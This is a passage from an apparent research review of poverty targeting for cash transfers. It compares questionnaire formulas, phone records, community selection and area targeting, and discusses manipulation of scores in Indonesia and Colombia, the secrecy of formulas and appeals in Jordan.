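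The researchers fitted each model on three-quarters of the surveyed households, tested it on the rest and repeated this with 100 random splits. Rank correlation measures how closely a method's ordering of households matches their order by consumption, with 1 for a perfect match:

| Method | Share of the poorest 21% reached | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire, lasso regression | 52% | 0.65 |
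| Questionnaire, ordinary regression | 51% | 0.65 |
| Questionnaire, random forest | 48% | 0.62 |
| Scorecard with ten questions | 42% | 0.51 |
| Index of possessions | 40% | 0.46 |
| Phone records | 32% | 0.23 |
| Residents' private ratings | 31% | 0.32 |
| Community meetings | 26% | 0.15 |
| Poverty map based partly on satellite data | 24% | 0.09 |
| Lottery | 21% | 0.00 |

An ordinary regression on the questionnaire answers did as well as the tuned regression, and the random forest did slightly worse. Targeting by phone records reached a share of the poor 11 percentage points higher than a lottery did, and targeting by questionnaire reached a share 31 points higher. The questionnaire did best in every kind of neighbourhood the researchers examined.

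The area was small and fairly uniform, which probably lowered every score. This particularly affected the satellite-based map, because it gives everyone in the same place the same estimate. Satellite data work better over larger areas, as in the Togolese cost simulation, where they alone replaced the questionnaire at an extra cost of 18 per cent. Gualavisi and Newhouse (2024) ranked villages in Malawi by combining satellite data with a household survey, and the ranking had a 0.75 correlation with the villages' actual welfare. But they did not test it on held-out data, and ranking villages doesn't show which families within them are poor.

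The methods also picked different people. Targeting by phone records favoured households that made few calls and had few social connections, and the community meetings favoured widows and widowers. The organisers had asked residents to judge "socio-economic status", so some apparent errors in the meetings' choices may reflect a different idea of poverty, as in Indonesia.

Aiken and colleagues found that a model using both phone features and questionnaire answers was no more accurate than the questionnaire alone. Replacing the least poor households on the formula's list with the poorest from the phone list didn't help either. But in Afghanistan, combining phone records with assets and consumption was more accurate than using any one of them alone. The different benchmark may explain this, since the Afghan programme defined ultra-poor by several kinds of hardship, and no single source captured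 them all.

In October 2024, the researchers asked 1,100 households in villages that had received both kinds of transfer what they thought of how recipients were chosen. Respondents were 27 percentage points more likely to be satisfied with the community process than with the phone-based one, and 35 points more likely to call it fair. The comparison is rough, because the phone-based payment was over 30 times larger and had arrived seven months earlier. Organisers had also told residents almost nothing about how the phone method worked.

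### When cheap screening beats accurate screening

Once a phone model exists, scoring another household costs almost nothing, whereas a questionnaire requires an interview with each one. Aiken and colleagues therefore compared the welfare gains from each method on the same budget. They subtracted the screening cost from the budget, divided the rest equally among the selected households and calculated total welfare with the same function as Hanna and Olken, setting s to 3. They expressed each gain as a share of what perfect, free selection would achieve.

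In Bangladesh, the questionnaire achieved 58.5 per cent of the possible gain, phone records 45.1 per cent, community meetings 38.8 per cent and a lottery 32.6 per cent. In the Togolese programme, phone records achieved slightly more than the questionnaire, 68.1 per cent against 65.7 per cent. Phone records were more accurate relative to the questionnaire in Togo than in Bangladesh, and the Togolese programme screened twice as many households on a similar budget.

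The result depends mainly on the budget per household screened, which is the total budget divided by all the households examined, whether or not they are selected. Phone records do better below these thresholds:

| Where accuracy was measured | Cost per interview | Phone records better if the budget per household screened is under | Interview cost as a share of that budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | $1.25 | $4 | 31% |
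| Bangladesh | $4 | $15 | 27% |
| Togo | $1.25 | $31 | 4% |
| Togo | $4 | $51 | 8% |

In Bangladesh, where the questionnaire was much more accurate, it was worth using even if it took more than a quarter of the budget. In Togo it stopped being worthwhile once it took 4 to 8 per cent. The actual programmes had budgets of about $50 per household screened in Bangladesh and $24 in Togo.

The budget per household screened is what each household would get if the government shared the money equally without screening. Phone records are therefore better than a questionnaire mainly in programmes where a universal transfer would pay each household less than a threshold of between $4 and $51. Bangladesh's government cash programmes have between 24 cents and about $7 per household. At $4 an interview, phone records would be the better choice for all of them, unless several programmes shared one registry.

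Aiken and colleagues applied the two $4 thresholds to the cash assistance budgets of 95 countries. In 66 countries the budget was above $51 per household, so the questionnaire would do more good. In 10 it was below $15, so phone records would do more good. In the other 19, which were in between, the better method depends on whether phone records would work as well as in Togo or as badly as in Bangladesh.

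The calculation assumes a single round of payments. If a government used one set of interviews for three years of transfers, a $15 threshold would fall to about $5 a year, provided the answers stayed accurate. The calculation also includes the cost of the phone method's training survey but not the cost of building the model or getting access to the records. In Bangladesh, the regulator had to approve the use of the data, and the operators' own staff calculated the features so that the researchers never saw the raw records. A rejected family would also find it harder to dispute a score based on 1,578 features of its phone use than one based on its roof and refrigerator.

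### Households without phones

In the Bangladeshi programme, a household without a phone could not get the $300 transfer. In the test, Aiken and colleagues could not score 6 per cent of households from phone records, because the households gave no number, refused consent or had a number that didn't appear in the operators' data. The researchers ranked these households last, so the 32 per cent figure already includes the harm to them. Households without phones made up about 4 per cent of the sample and were no poorer than the rest, with average consumption of $6.49 per person a day compared with $6.15.

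Exclusion was a much bigger problem in Afghanistan, where 72 per cent of ultra-poor households owned a phone, compared with 88 per cent of other households. A programme open only to phone owners would have missed 28 per cent of the ultra-poor even if its model made no mistakes. The researchers found that targeting was poor if households without phones were ineligible, but remained accurate if the programme treated them all as ultra-poor.

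Giving priority to households without phones would be hard in a small programme. The survey deliberately included far more ultra-poor households than a random sample would. In the villages, only about 6 per cent of households were ultra-poor, so the ownership figures imply that 13 per cent of all households had no phone and that only about one in eight of those was ultra-poor. If a programme had places for 6 per cent of households, those without phones would fill every place, and most would be outside the target group.

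In Togo, people without access to a phone could not receive Novissi because the government paid it through mobile money. The Togolese accuracy figures cover only people whose phone records the researchers could match, so the 50 per cent reached in the national simulation is probably too high for the population as a whole. The 2026 comparison of four countries has the same limit, since it tested predictions only for phone subscribers.

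### Larger and general-purpose models

The phone studies use algorithms that were already standard ten years ago, and the 2026 four-country study still used lasso, random forests and gradient boosting. No study published in 2026 appears to have tested how well a general-purpose language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, chooses the recipients of a cash transfer.

The closest work concerns rich countries or other outcomes. *HouseholdBench* (Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models on 32 prediction tasks from six American household surveys, including some on consumption and income. Most of the models predicted better than a rule that assumes nothing changes, and the best cut the error on numerical outcomes by 12.2 per cent. But the models had information about each household's past behaviour, and a government with that information about poor families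 would have much less need of a proxy means test.

Language models may also make predictions that vary too little, as ordinary regression does. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (2026) used World Values Survey data and found that the models' predictions of people's well-being varied much less than the real answers, though they largely preserved the differences between social and economic groups. If predictions of consumption bunched together in the same way, a programme with a fixed poverty line would select too few households, as it does with a weak regression formula.

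## Models of what better prediction is worth compared with more money or more places

A government with extra money for a transfer programme can buy a more accurate model, pay more households or raise each payment. Accuracy tests alone can't show which would do the most good. Computer scientists have recently built models that compare these choices.

### The prediction-access ratio

Perdomo (2023), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, proposed comparing the gain from serving slightly more people with the gain from predicting slightly better. The prediction-access ratio is the first gain divided by the second. If the ratio is 3, adding places is the better use of money unless a step in coverage costs more than three times as much as an equal step in accuracy.

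Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, applied the ratio to programmes that look for the people in greatest need. Their measure of success is the share of the target group that gets a place, or 100 per cent minus the exclusion error. If predictions and real values are jointly normal, as in the bell-curve calculations for simulated formulas, that share is

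V = Φ₂(Φ⁻¹(α), Φ⁻¹(β); √R²) / β

Here α is the targeting quota and β is the target group's share of the population. Φ⁻¹(α) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share α of the population below it. Φ₂ is the probability that two standard normal variables with correlation √R² fall below Φ⁻¹(α) and Φ⁻¹(β) respectively, which equals the share of the population that is both selected and in the target group.

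Take the district of 1,000 households again, with 200 poor households and a formula with an R² of 0.42. The table compares a programme that has 200 places with one that has 20:

| | 200 places | 20 places |
|---|---|---|
| Poor households reached now | about 106 | about 16 |
| Added by 10 more places | 3.4 | 7.1 |
| Added by raising R² from 0.42 to 0.43 | 1.05 | 0.16 |
| Prediction-access ratio | about 3 | about 45 |

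The ratio is much higher for the small programme because it selects only a few households with very low scores, most of which are poor. A perfect formula would redirect only the four or so places that go to better-off families, while each extra place has about a 70 per cent chance of going to a poor household.

If each place costs $100, a rise of 0.01 in R² is worth about $300 in the larger programme, or 30 cents for each household in the district. In the smaller programme it is worth about 2 cents per household. New data that cost $4 per household would have to raise the larger programme's R² by about 0.12 to do as much good as spending the same money on more places. If the programme paid each recipient household $900 over three years, a rise of about 0.01 would be enough.

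Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues showed that better prediction is most valuable when a model explains almost nothing, or when it is nearly perfect and there are about as many places as people in need. They compared the gain from adding a small number of places with the gain from an equally small improvement in R². For an R² between 0.15 and 0.85, adding places helps at least as much if the programme has no more places than target households and the target group is between 3 and 50 per cent of the population. Most proxy means tests have an R² in that range.

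The measure has two limitations for cash transfers. It doesn't count a payment to a better-off family as a loss, and it assumes that extra places are funded with extra money, not by making payments smaller.

Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues also tested the idea on the records of 274,515 German jobseekers, using a gradient-boosting model to predict how long each would stay unemployed. A decision tree four questions deep had an R² about 5 per cent lower than that model and found 1 to 8 per cent fewer of the people most at risk. The tree fits on a sheet of paper and caseworkers can explain it, so an employment office might prefer to use it and offer help to a few more people.

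### Interviews or payments in Ethiopia

*On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* tests the same trade-off in a simulation for Ethiopia, using a 2015 survey of 4,694 households instead of a bell curve. About a third of Ethiopians lived on less than $3 a day. A short interview cost $13 per household and each selected household received $100 a year, both in purchasing-power dollars. The payment was about 8 per cent of an average household's annual consumption.

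The planner chose what share of households to interview and what share to pay. Households without an interview received the average score, so the programme could reach them only by chance. Better prediction here meant interviewing more households and scoring them with the same formula.

The analysis started from a programme that interviewed 20 per cent of households and paid 5 per cent. For every 100 households, it spent $260 on interviews and $500 on transfers, so screening took about a third of the budget. Paying an extra percentage point of households reached far more poor people than interviewing an extra point, but a payment cost about eight times as much as an interview, so the gains per dollar were similar. The programme therefore already divided its money efficiently, and as the budget grew the best plan expanded interviews and payments together.

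The answer changed when the researchers used Hanna and Olken's welfare function, with s set to 3. More interviews then did more good than more payments over much of the range, and much of a small budget should go on interviews first. The starting programme chose one in four of the households it interviewed, and by interviewing twice as many it could choose one in eight. The number of poor people reached might rise only a little, because many of those already chosen were poor. But the new recipients would be poorer, and the welfare function, unlike a simple count, gives more weight to payments to poorer people.

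The researchers then fixed the interview rate at 20 per cent and varied the payment. With a small budget, the best plan paid larger sums to fewer households. Past a certain budget, it switched abruptly to paying smaller sums to many households. When they let all three choices vary together, the switch became gradual.

These results depend on costs in a single year. If a programme used one interview for three years of payments, interviews would be cheaper relative to transfers and the best plan would include more of them. The formula predicted each household's total consumption instead of consumption per person, which tends to make small households look poorer than they are.

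### Choosing areas instead of households

A government can also save the cost of individual prediction by paying everyone in the poorest areas. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2024), in *Allocation Requires Prediction Only if Inequality Is Low*, worked out when this is better. In their basic model, everyone below a certain level of welfare gains the same amount from help, and those above it gain less. They compare two planners. One pays for predictions about each person and helps those with the lowest scores. The other knows only what share of people in each area are well off, and starts with the areas where that share is lowest.

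Suppose the shares are spread evenly around their average. The planner who chooses areas does at least as well whenever

p/B ≥ ρ(1 − g(1 − B/C))

Here p is the price of the predictions, B is the budget, C is the cost of helping everyone, ρ is the average share of people who are well off, and g measures how much areas differ. Suppose half of all people are well off and the budget could cover a tenth of the population. If the share of well-off people ranges from 10 per cent in the poorest area to 90 per cent in the richest, g is 0.8, and even perfect individual predictions can be worth buying only if they cost less than 14 per cent of the budget. If the share ranges only from 40 to 60 per cent, the limit rises to 41 per cent.

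A programme that interviews households at $4 each and pays $300 to one in ten spends about 12 per cent of its budget on screening. Real formulas are far from perfect, so in very unequal countries such a programme might do as well by choosing areas instead of individual households. *Good Allocations from Bad Estimates* (2026) adds that a planner choosing between groups needs only very rough estimates of how much each group would gain.

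The model favours areas in one respect, because it gives no extra credit for finding the poorest people among those who need help. Evidence from an American housing programme also weakens the case for targeting areas. *Who Pays the RENT?* (2025) compared ways of choosing which properties to visit to prevent evictions, and individual predictions found more high-risk properties than choosing neighbourhoods did, although the city was highly segregated.

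Targeting by individual traits also did better than targeting by location in the 34-country cost estimates. But those estimates were for a very large programme, and Shirali and colleagues' result suggests that targeting by area is better for small ones.

### Paying differently on the same predictions

A programme can also get more from its existing model by changing how it turns predictions into payments. The September 2026 version of *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* starts from a rule that treats each prediction as exact and gives the most money to households predicted to be furthest below the poverty line. The lowest predictions are often too low, so this rule pays large sums to some households that need much less.

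The alternative rule first estimates how consumption is spread across the whole population. It then adjusts each household's predicted shortfall towards what that spread makes plausible, with a larger adjustment for less certain predictions. The study tested both rules on surveys from nine African countries, with a budget equal to 0.5 per cent of the poverty line per person. The last column shows how much each rule reduced the squared distance between households' consumption and the poverty line, as a share of the reduction possible with perfect information:

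| Prediction and payment rule | Poor people reached | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression, treated as exact | 7.0% | 14.6% |
| Gradient boosting, treated as exact | 11.0% | 20.7% |
| Ordinary regression, adjusted for uncertainty | 12.3% | 24.5% |

Changing the payment rule therefore did more than changing the algorithm. The adjusted rule also achieved the same reduction in the poverty gap as the original rule while spending 6.7 per cent less. The saving was smallest in Tanzania, at 1.9 per cent, or about $2.6 million a year for a programme the size of the country's main one in 2015.

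A real programme would probably gain less. The study fitted each formula on only 500 households, far fewer than most national surveys cover. The adjustment corrects only for uncertainty from a small sample, and its advantage shrank with 1,000 households. Most programmes also pay every recipient the same amount, so they don't make the very large payments that the new rule cuts back. The new rule reached more of the very poorest but with smaller sums, and closed 2.8 per cent of their total shortfall, compared with 3.0 per cent under the original rule.

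In Ethiopia, where the formula was weakest, all three approaches did worse on this measure than paying nobody, because it counts money that lifts a household above the poverty line as a loss.

### What a far more capable model could add

Better prediction could cut the cost of nearly ending extreme poverty by at most about three-quarters, based on the estimates in *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?*. How much of that saving a more capable model could deliver depends on why current predictions are wrong.

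A better algorithm can remove only part of the error, because the questionnaire answers limit how accurate any prediction can be. Current formulas may already be close to that limit, since ordinary regression and more flexible methods performed about equally well on the questionnaire in Bangladesh and across the nine African countries. But all of these methods were trained on at most a few thousand households, so they could have missed the same patterns.

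Larger surveys would help to find out, and they are cheap compared with transfers. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that if making surveys 10 per cent larger cut the cost of transfers by another 1 per cent, the world would save about $3 billion a year for tens of millions of dollars in extra data collection. A more capable model may also extract more information from phone records and satellite images, which analysts now reduce to summary numbers before making predictions. Nobody knows how much information about consumption is lost in those summaries.

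The second source of error is missing information, such as an illness or a debt that the questionnaire doesn't ask about. Perdomo argues that where governments already hold large datasets, the main way to improve prediction is to collect more facts about each person, and that a new algorithm or more computing power helps much less. Collecting those facts costs money and reduces people's privacy.

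The third source is the measure of consumption itself. Suppose that a fifth of the variation in a survey's consumption figures is random error, such as forgotten purchases. A model that predicted everyone's true consumption exactly would have an R² of only 0.8 on that survey and, by the earlier bell-curve calculation, would appear to miss about a quarter of the poorest fifth. A formula with a measured R² of 0.5 would explain about 63 per cent of the variation in true consumption, so a new model would have less room to improve on it than the measured R² suggests.

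Consumption also changes, so the ideal payment can differ from year to year and even from month to month. A more capable model can't follow these changes from an old interview. It would need information that is updated when the family's situation changes. Even then, officials would have to decide whether to help people who are poor this month or people who are poor over a whole year.

*The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (2025) models a planner who can help people now or wait for more accurate predictions. Waiting can reduce total welfare when people's needs are very unequal, and a large budget also strengthens the case for acting early.

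### Records of income and spending

Some new information would bring a proxy means test closer to a test of income, because it records money directly instead of the possessions that money once bought. Each kind of record covers a different part of the population:

| Record | What it measures | People it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tax and social insurance | Reported earnings | Farmers, street traders and unpaid family workers |
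| Bank and mobile money | Money received and spent through an account | People who are paid and pay in cash |
| Electricity and water bills | One part of consumption, usually monthly | Households without their own meter |

Pritadrajati (2026) warns in *Can better poverty prediction lead to better social protection?* that a model can become more accurate on average and still miss the same households. Someone who sells food from home, or works on a farm only at harvest, may leave almost no record.

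The records are therefore more useful for ruling out better-off families than for finding the poorest. Suppose that 300 of the 800 better-off households in the district have a salary on record, and none of the poor ones do. Excluding those 300 from a lottery for 200 places would raise the number of poor households reached from 40 to 57. The other 500 better-off households would still be in the draw with the 200 poor ones. A proxy means test would gain less than the lottery, because it can already identify many salaried families by their homes and possessions.

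Even extensive records don't guarantee good predictions. The German model of unemployment drew on decades of job, benefit and training records and had an R² of only 0.15. However, predicting how long someone will be out of work is harder than estimating what a household consumes today. In a later analysis of German records, *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* found that people's past dealings with the employment agency provided most of the gain, and four other groups of data added little. A government may therefore need only one or two good data sources, but it has to find out which ones.

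Using income records can also change how people work. Pritadrajati studied Indonesia's cash transfers of 2005, 2008 and 2013. In the year after the later rounds, formal employment among recipients fell by about 8 per cent relative to its average, mainly because fewer people moved into formal jobs. Total employment fell by about 2 per cent, and both effects were short-lived. The payments didn't fall as earnings rose, but officials used job status and occupation to rank households, and families near the cut-off may have feared losing future help if they took a formal job. Formal employment also fell in Uruguay, where eligibility depended directly on registered earnings. If families respond to a more accurate test by staying out of registered work, the government loses some of the records the test relies on.

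## Manipulation of the score and the case for keeping the formula secret

Families who avoid formal jobs to protect a future transfer are guessing how the government ranks them. If they knew the exact formula, they could also work out which possessions to hide. Most governments therefore keep the formula's weights secret, although anyone who has answered the questionnaire knows what it asks. In Indonesia, only a few officials in Jakarta know the formula.

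Secrecy also stops a rejected family from checking its score. Whether secrecy is worth this drawback depends on who manipulates scores and whether they need the formula to do it.

### Hidden televisions in Indonesia

A proxy means test implicitly taxes the possessions it asks about, and a tax on visible possessions can change what people own. When England and Scotland taxed windows in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, some owners boarded theirs up. In *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests*, Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2020) estimated that Indonesia's test implicitly taxed any extra consumption at about 15 per cent for a family that fully understood the formula.

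To test whether families respond to questions about assets, researchers added some to the government's 2015 registration survey of 25 million households. Enumerators asked about flat-screen televisions in randomly chosen provinces and about the number of rooms in the others. A separate random draw determined whether they asked about SIM cards or a modern toilet. The government had repeated 26 of its 29 earlier questions about assets, so families could expect the new ones to be asked again. Families didn't know that the government would leave the new answers out of the formula.

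About six months later, the national household survey covered some 291,000 households. The survey has no link to benefits, but in provinces where enumerators had asked about televisions, reported ownership was 1.7 percentage points (15 per cent) lower. A year later the difference had disappeared. The questions about SIM cards, rooms and toilets had no detectable effect on what people reported.

The researchers then obtained sales figures from a market research firm whose retailers sell 85 to 90 per cent of large flat-screen televisions. Sales would have had to drop by 61 per cent to explain the fall in reported ownership. They didn't drop, and the researchers could rule out a decline of more than about 4 per cent, so families were hiding televisions they already had. Phone companies' records showed no clear fall in SIM cards either, although the data are too noisy to exclude a drop of about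 a third.

A television is easy to hide under a cloth, but rooms are harder to hide because enumerators usually walk through them. Banerjee and colleagues re-estimated the formula with the new questions included and found that televisions also offered the largest gain from lying. Many owners could raise their chance of a benefit by 12 percentage points by denying that they had one, compared with 3.5 to 7 points for the other items. Families couldn't have known these figures, but they could guess that a flat screen, which only 11 per cent of households owned, would make them look rich.

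The effect on who gets paid would be small. If 1.7 per cent of households hid a television and each raised its chance of selection by 12 percentage points, about 0.2 per cent of all households would gain a place as a result. But families can hide several things at once, and they have more reason to lie to an enumerator who is registering them for benefits. The experiment couldn't measure lying at registration, because only the provinces with the television question had answers to it. The formula also stayed secret, so the results don't show how families would respond to a published one.

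### Scores just below 47 in Colombia

Colombia's first SISBEN census, carried out between 1994 and 2003, gave each family a score from 0 for the poorest to 100. Urban families that scored 47 or less qualified for subsidised health insurance, and later for other benefits. The central government supplied the questionnaire and the software, but municipalities ran the interviews and entered the answers.

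At first, some local politicians held more interviews before elections, since many residents believed an interview was enough to qualify. Some time after July 1997, the central government explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998, the number of families dropped sharply just above a score of 47, and the drop grew in later years. Camacho and Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, attribute the drop to corruption.

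They checked other explanations using records of about 18 million people. The formula doesn't favour scores just below 47. National household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, scored the same way, show no drop at 47, so the 1999 recession can't explain the drop in these records. Municipalities also didn't shift interviews towards poorer neighbourhoods enough to explain it.

Several patterns suggest that officials were responsible for the manipulation. Camacho and Conover found about 415,000 people whose answers were suspiciously similar to those of other families interviewed in the same municipality and month. Of these people, 97 per cent scored below the cut-off, compared with about half of the people in the 1993 survey. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people in a single day. They lived in different neighbourhoods, but all had the same score of 31, the same schooling,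 earnings and possessions, and the same supervisor and data-entry clerk. In most of the census the recorded score matched the answers, so whoever cheated had usually changed the answers and let the software calculate the score.

The drop at 47 was also larger where the previous mayoral election had been close, but only in the six months before a vote. It was slightly smaller in places with more community organisations or newspaper readers, both of which may make cheating riskier.

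By a rough calculation, cheating changed the scores of about three million people in a country of 40 million. That number equals a third of those who should have qualified, and the cost was about 7 per cent of the health and social security budget. Some of the three million may have been poor people whom the formula had wrongly excluded, so changing their scores would have corrected an error.

The method is much better at detecting manipulation by officials than by households. A family that hides a refrigerator lowers its score by a few points without knowing what its final score will be, so its lie doesn't produce a sharp drop at 47. The Colombian figures therefore can't show how much ordinary families lied.

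### Colombia's secret formula and the objections to it

When Colombia began a second census in 2003, it used a new questionnaire and kept the new formula secret. It also restricted interviews and the award of benefits before elections in some municipalities. Because these changes came together, less manipulation in the second census wouldn't show that secrecy was the cause. Camacho and Conover cite a 2008 study by Bottia, Cardona and Medina that documents that individuals still manipulated the second census.

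The main objection to secrecy is that officials don't need the weights to make a family look poor. They can record a dirt floor and no refrigerator, as Cambodia's local enumerators may have done. Knowing the formula lets them work out how many answers they need to change. A dishonest official who doesn't know it may change more of them, and the false scores will be scattered well below the cut-off, where they are harder to spot than a cluster at 47.

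Secrecy also makes outside checks harder. Camacho and Conover could recalculate scores from the recorded answers only because they had the formula. Without it, researchers could still look for identical answers, but they couldn't detect scores that don't match the answers. Honest families also couldn't tell whether a mistake in their record had raised or lowered their score.

Governments can protect a formula in other ways. Camacho and Conover recommend heavier penalties, better detection, and selecting recipients outside election periods. Colombia has also planned to link SISBEN to more government databases, which was expected to raise the cost from about $2.50 to $6 per application, according to *Evidence Base for the Costs of Poverty Targeting*. Such links can expose an undeclared salary or car, but not a hidden television.

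### Why phone habits are easier to change than a roof

Phone-based prediction prevents one kind of cheating, because a family can't lie about records that the operator keeps. But the family can change how it uses its phone, which usually costs much less than changing its house. In Bangladesh, for example, a family could look poorer by buying the same total phone credit in smaller top-ups.

Companies that lend by phone already face attempts to manipulate their scores. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) cites a news report about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's scoring rule and took $30,000 in one day.

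To measure how easily people change their habits, the researchers gave 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi an app that recorded calls, texts and other phone use. In some weeks participants got a flat payment, which showed their normal behaviour. In others the app paid them for one habit, such as 12 shillings (12 US cents) for each incoming call. The table shows the implied weekly response of a typical participant to a reward of one cent per action, calculated from the full list of costs that Björkegren and colleagues published in 2026:

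| Habit | Extra actions a week |
|---|---|
| Texts sent | about 30 |
| Calls made | 2.1 |
| Calls received | 0.9 |
| People called during working hours | 0.6 |
| People who send the participant a text | 0.2 |

The figure for texts is imprecise, but the order makes sense, because people can easily send more texts, but getting texts from more people depends on others. Average call length hardly changed. In general, complex measures, such as how much a person's use varies from day to day, were harder to change than simple counts. A model with hundreds of features may therefore be harder to game than one with only a few, provided that it doesn't rely heavily on habits that are easy to change.

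A transfer programme would often reward people for using their phones less, and participants in Nairobi responded less to penalties for an action than to rewards for it. But a $300 grant is also worth far more effort than the few dollars a week at stake there.

### A rule that allows for gaming

Björkegren and colleagues used these costs to build a rule that accounts for how people respond to it. Suppose a rule adds β cents to a person's payment for each call, and making n more calls than usual costs the person ½cn² cents in money and trouble. The person gains most by making β/c extra calls, so someone who normally makes x calls will make x + β/c under the rule. A standard method chooses the β that best predicts income from x, while the robust method chooses the β that best predicts it from x + β/c.

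If c were the same for everyone, gaming would do no harm, because every total would rise by the same amount and the rule could subtract it. The 2022 review by Banerjee and colleagues reaches a similar result for stated incomes. If everyone finds lying equally hard, they all understate their income by the same amount, and a government that knows the amount can target as well as if they had told the truth. Gaming does harm when some people can do it more easily than others. In Nairobi, participants near the top of the range for gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their habits as those near the bottom.

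The robust rule therefore puts less weight on habits that are easy to change. The standard rule for predicting income deducted 0.40 cents for each text sent, while the robust rule deducted 0.11 cents.

Companies usually combine secrecy with regular retraining to account for changes in people's behaviour. The researchers simulated an extreme case in which retraining never produced a stable model. Each retraining shifted weight to habits that people hadn't yet changed, people then changed those habits, and the error stayed more than 150 times as high as with the robust rule.

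### What openness cost

In the last stage, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) to participants whose phone use resembled that of, for example, a high earner or an intelligent person. Some knew only the target. Others also saw the formula and a calculator that showed what each change would earn them. The table gives the typical gap between what the rule paid and what it should have paid, averaged over all the targets:

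| Rule | Formula secret | Formula published |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Publishing the standard rule raised its error by 23 per cent. The published robust rule had an error 9.3 per cent higher than the secret standard rule, and the researchers give this figure as the remaining loss of accuracy from publishing. Its error was about 11 per cent higher than that of the secret robust rule.

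Keeping the formula secret confused participants. When they knew only the target, 38.5 per cent of the estimated changes in their habits were in the direction that the rule rewarded, compared with 75.4 per cent when they could see the formula.

These percentages may not apply to a proxy means test. For the income target alone, publishing the standard rule raised its error by less than 4 per cent, which could easily be due to chance in groups of under 100. Phone habits explained less than 3 per cent of the variation in income among these participants, so the rule had little accuracy to lose. A questionnaire formula with an R² of 0.5 could lose much more accuracy.

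The published rules were also unusually simple. None used more than three habits, and the researchers rounded the weights because people in focus groups struggled with decimals. The experiment therefore doesn't show how people would respond to a published model with hundreds of features.

Governments may not need a large experiment to build a robust rule. Björkegren and colleagues also estimated the costs by asking people hypothetical questions. For the income target, a rule built on those answers achieved about four-fifths of the predicted improvement, but for the intelligence target it achieved none.

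### Households, officials and the limits of secrecy

The largest manipulation in these studies came from officials. In Colombia they changed three million scores, equivalent to 7.5 per cent of the population, while only 0.2 per cent of Indonesian households might have gained a place by hiding a television. The Indonesian figure covers a single question, so total cheating by households could be many times larger, but no study here measures it.

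The Colombian case is the best evidence for secrecy, because the cluster at 47 appeared only after officials learned the formula. But those officials also controlled the answers, so the case is a strong reason to keep local politicians away from data entry and checking, and a weaker reason to keep the formula from the public. Secrecy probably reduces precise gaming by households, as it did in Nairobi, but Indonesian families hid their televisions without knowing the formula. None of these studies compares a published proxy means test with a secret one in a running programme.

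More complex models could make formulas harder to guess even if governments publish them. Pritadrajati points out that families who can't tell what counts may stop trying to adjust their behaviour, or they may become more cautious and turn down any opportunity that might make them lose a future transfer.

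## Contesting a score: cases from Jordan, Kenya and Indonesia

Even where the formula is secret, an official can tell a rejected family why it didn't qualify and review its case. Contestability is a person's practical ability to learn why officials made a decision, challenge it before someone who can change it, and have it corrected. In recent disputes in Jordan, Kenya and Indonesia, households had very little of this ability.

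### What a successful appeal requires

A family contesting its score needs notice of the decision in time to act on it, and a reason specific to its case. It needs a way to correct wrong data, such as a car it sold last year that is still listed under its name. It may also want to challenge the formula itself, for example the weight on owning a house. The reviewer must have the power to change the result.

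Wrong data are the easiest problem to fix, because an official can look up the car's registration or visit the house. But in the earlier example of a district where a programme missed 100 poor families, only 20 had out-of-date answers. The formula had wrongly scored another 50 whose answers were correct and current.

Those 50 families have no mistake to point to. Even if the government published every weight, a family whose father is too ill to work could recalculate its score and would get the same result. Its complaint is that it is much poorer than other families that gave the same answers. It can show this only with evidence the formula doesn't use, such as hospital bills, and only if the rules let a reviewer consider it.

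A programme with a quota also needs places for people who win their appeals. Suppose the district's programme keeps back 20 of its 200 places. By the bell-curve calculation used earlier, with an R² of 0.42, the formula would have given about 7 of those places to poor families. If more than 7 of the 20 families that win appeals are poor, the programme reaches more poor families than it would without the reserve. Reviewers therefore don't have to be very accurate to improve on the formula, although reviews cost money and help only the families that appeal.

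### Jordan: "not among the poorest"

Jordan's main cash transfer, Takaful, went to about 120,000 households in 2022. For *Automated Neglect* (2023), Human Rights Watch interviewed 36 people or families who had applied, as well as officials and employees of shops that help people fill in the form. The organisation argues for universal benefits and its interviewees are not a representative sample, but it published the government's explanations of the system.

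The National Aid Fund (NAF), which runs Takaful, first removes households that don't meet its basic rules. Applicants must be Jordanian citizens below the poverty line, and can't own a car less than five years old or a business worth 3,000 dinars (about $4,200) or more. A formula with 57 indicators then ranks the rest, and NAF fills the places starting with the poorest. More than 400,000 households applied for the 120,000 places in the first half of 2022.

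Rejected households get a text message or an online notice that they are "not among the poorest". A family can't check this, because it depends on all the other applicants' scores, and the message doesn't show which indicators counted against the family. Some existing recipients lost the transfer without understanding why. The World Bank, which helped to finance the programme, told Human Rights Watch that NAF was looking for ways to notify people before their payments stopped.

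NAF takes most of its data from the records of 37 government agencies. A rejected applicant in the village of Burbaita said that the records still listed a car he had transferred fifteen days earlier, so he could point to a specific error. NAF can update a record and rank the household again, sometimes after a home visit.

Other wrong data come from the application form. NAF accepts living expenses only up to about 20 per cent above income, a limit it introduced because many applicants had declared high expenses and no income. Ten applicants told Human Rights Watch that they had raised their income or lowered their expenses so that the form would be accepted. One, who had lost his job as a pharmacist's assistant, entered an income of 300 dinars that he didn't have. When stated income is higher than the formula's estimate, NAF ranks the household by the stated figure, so a family can lose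 its place by overstating its income. If the family corrects the figure, the form may reject the application again.

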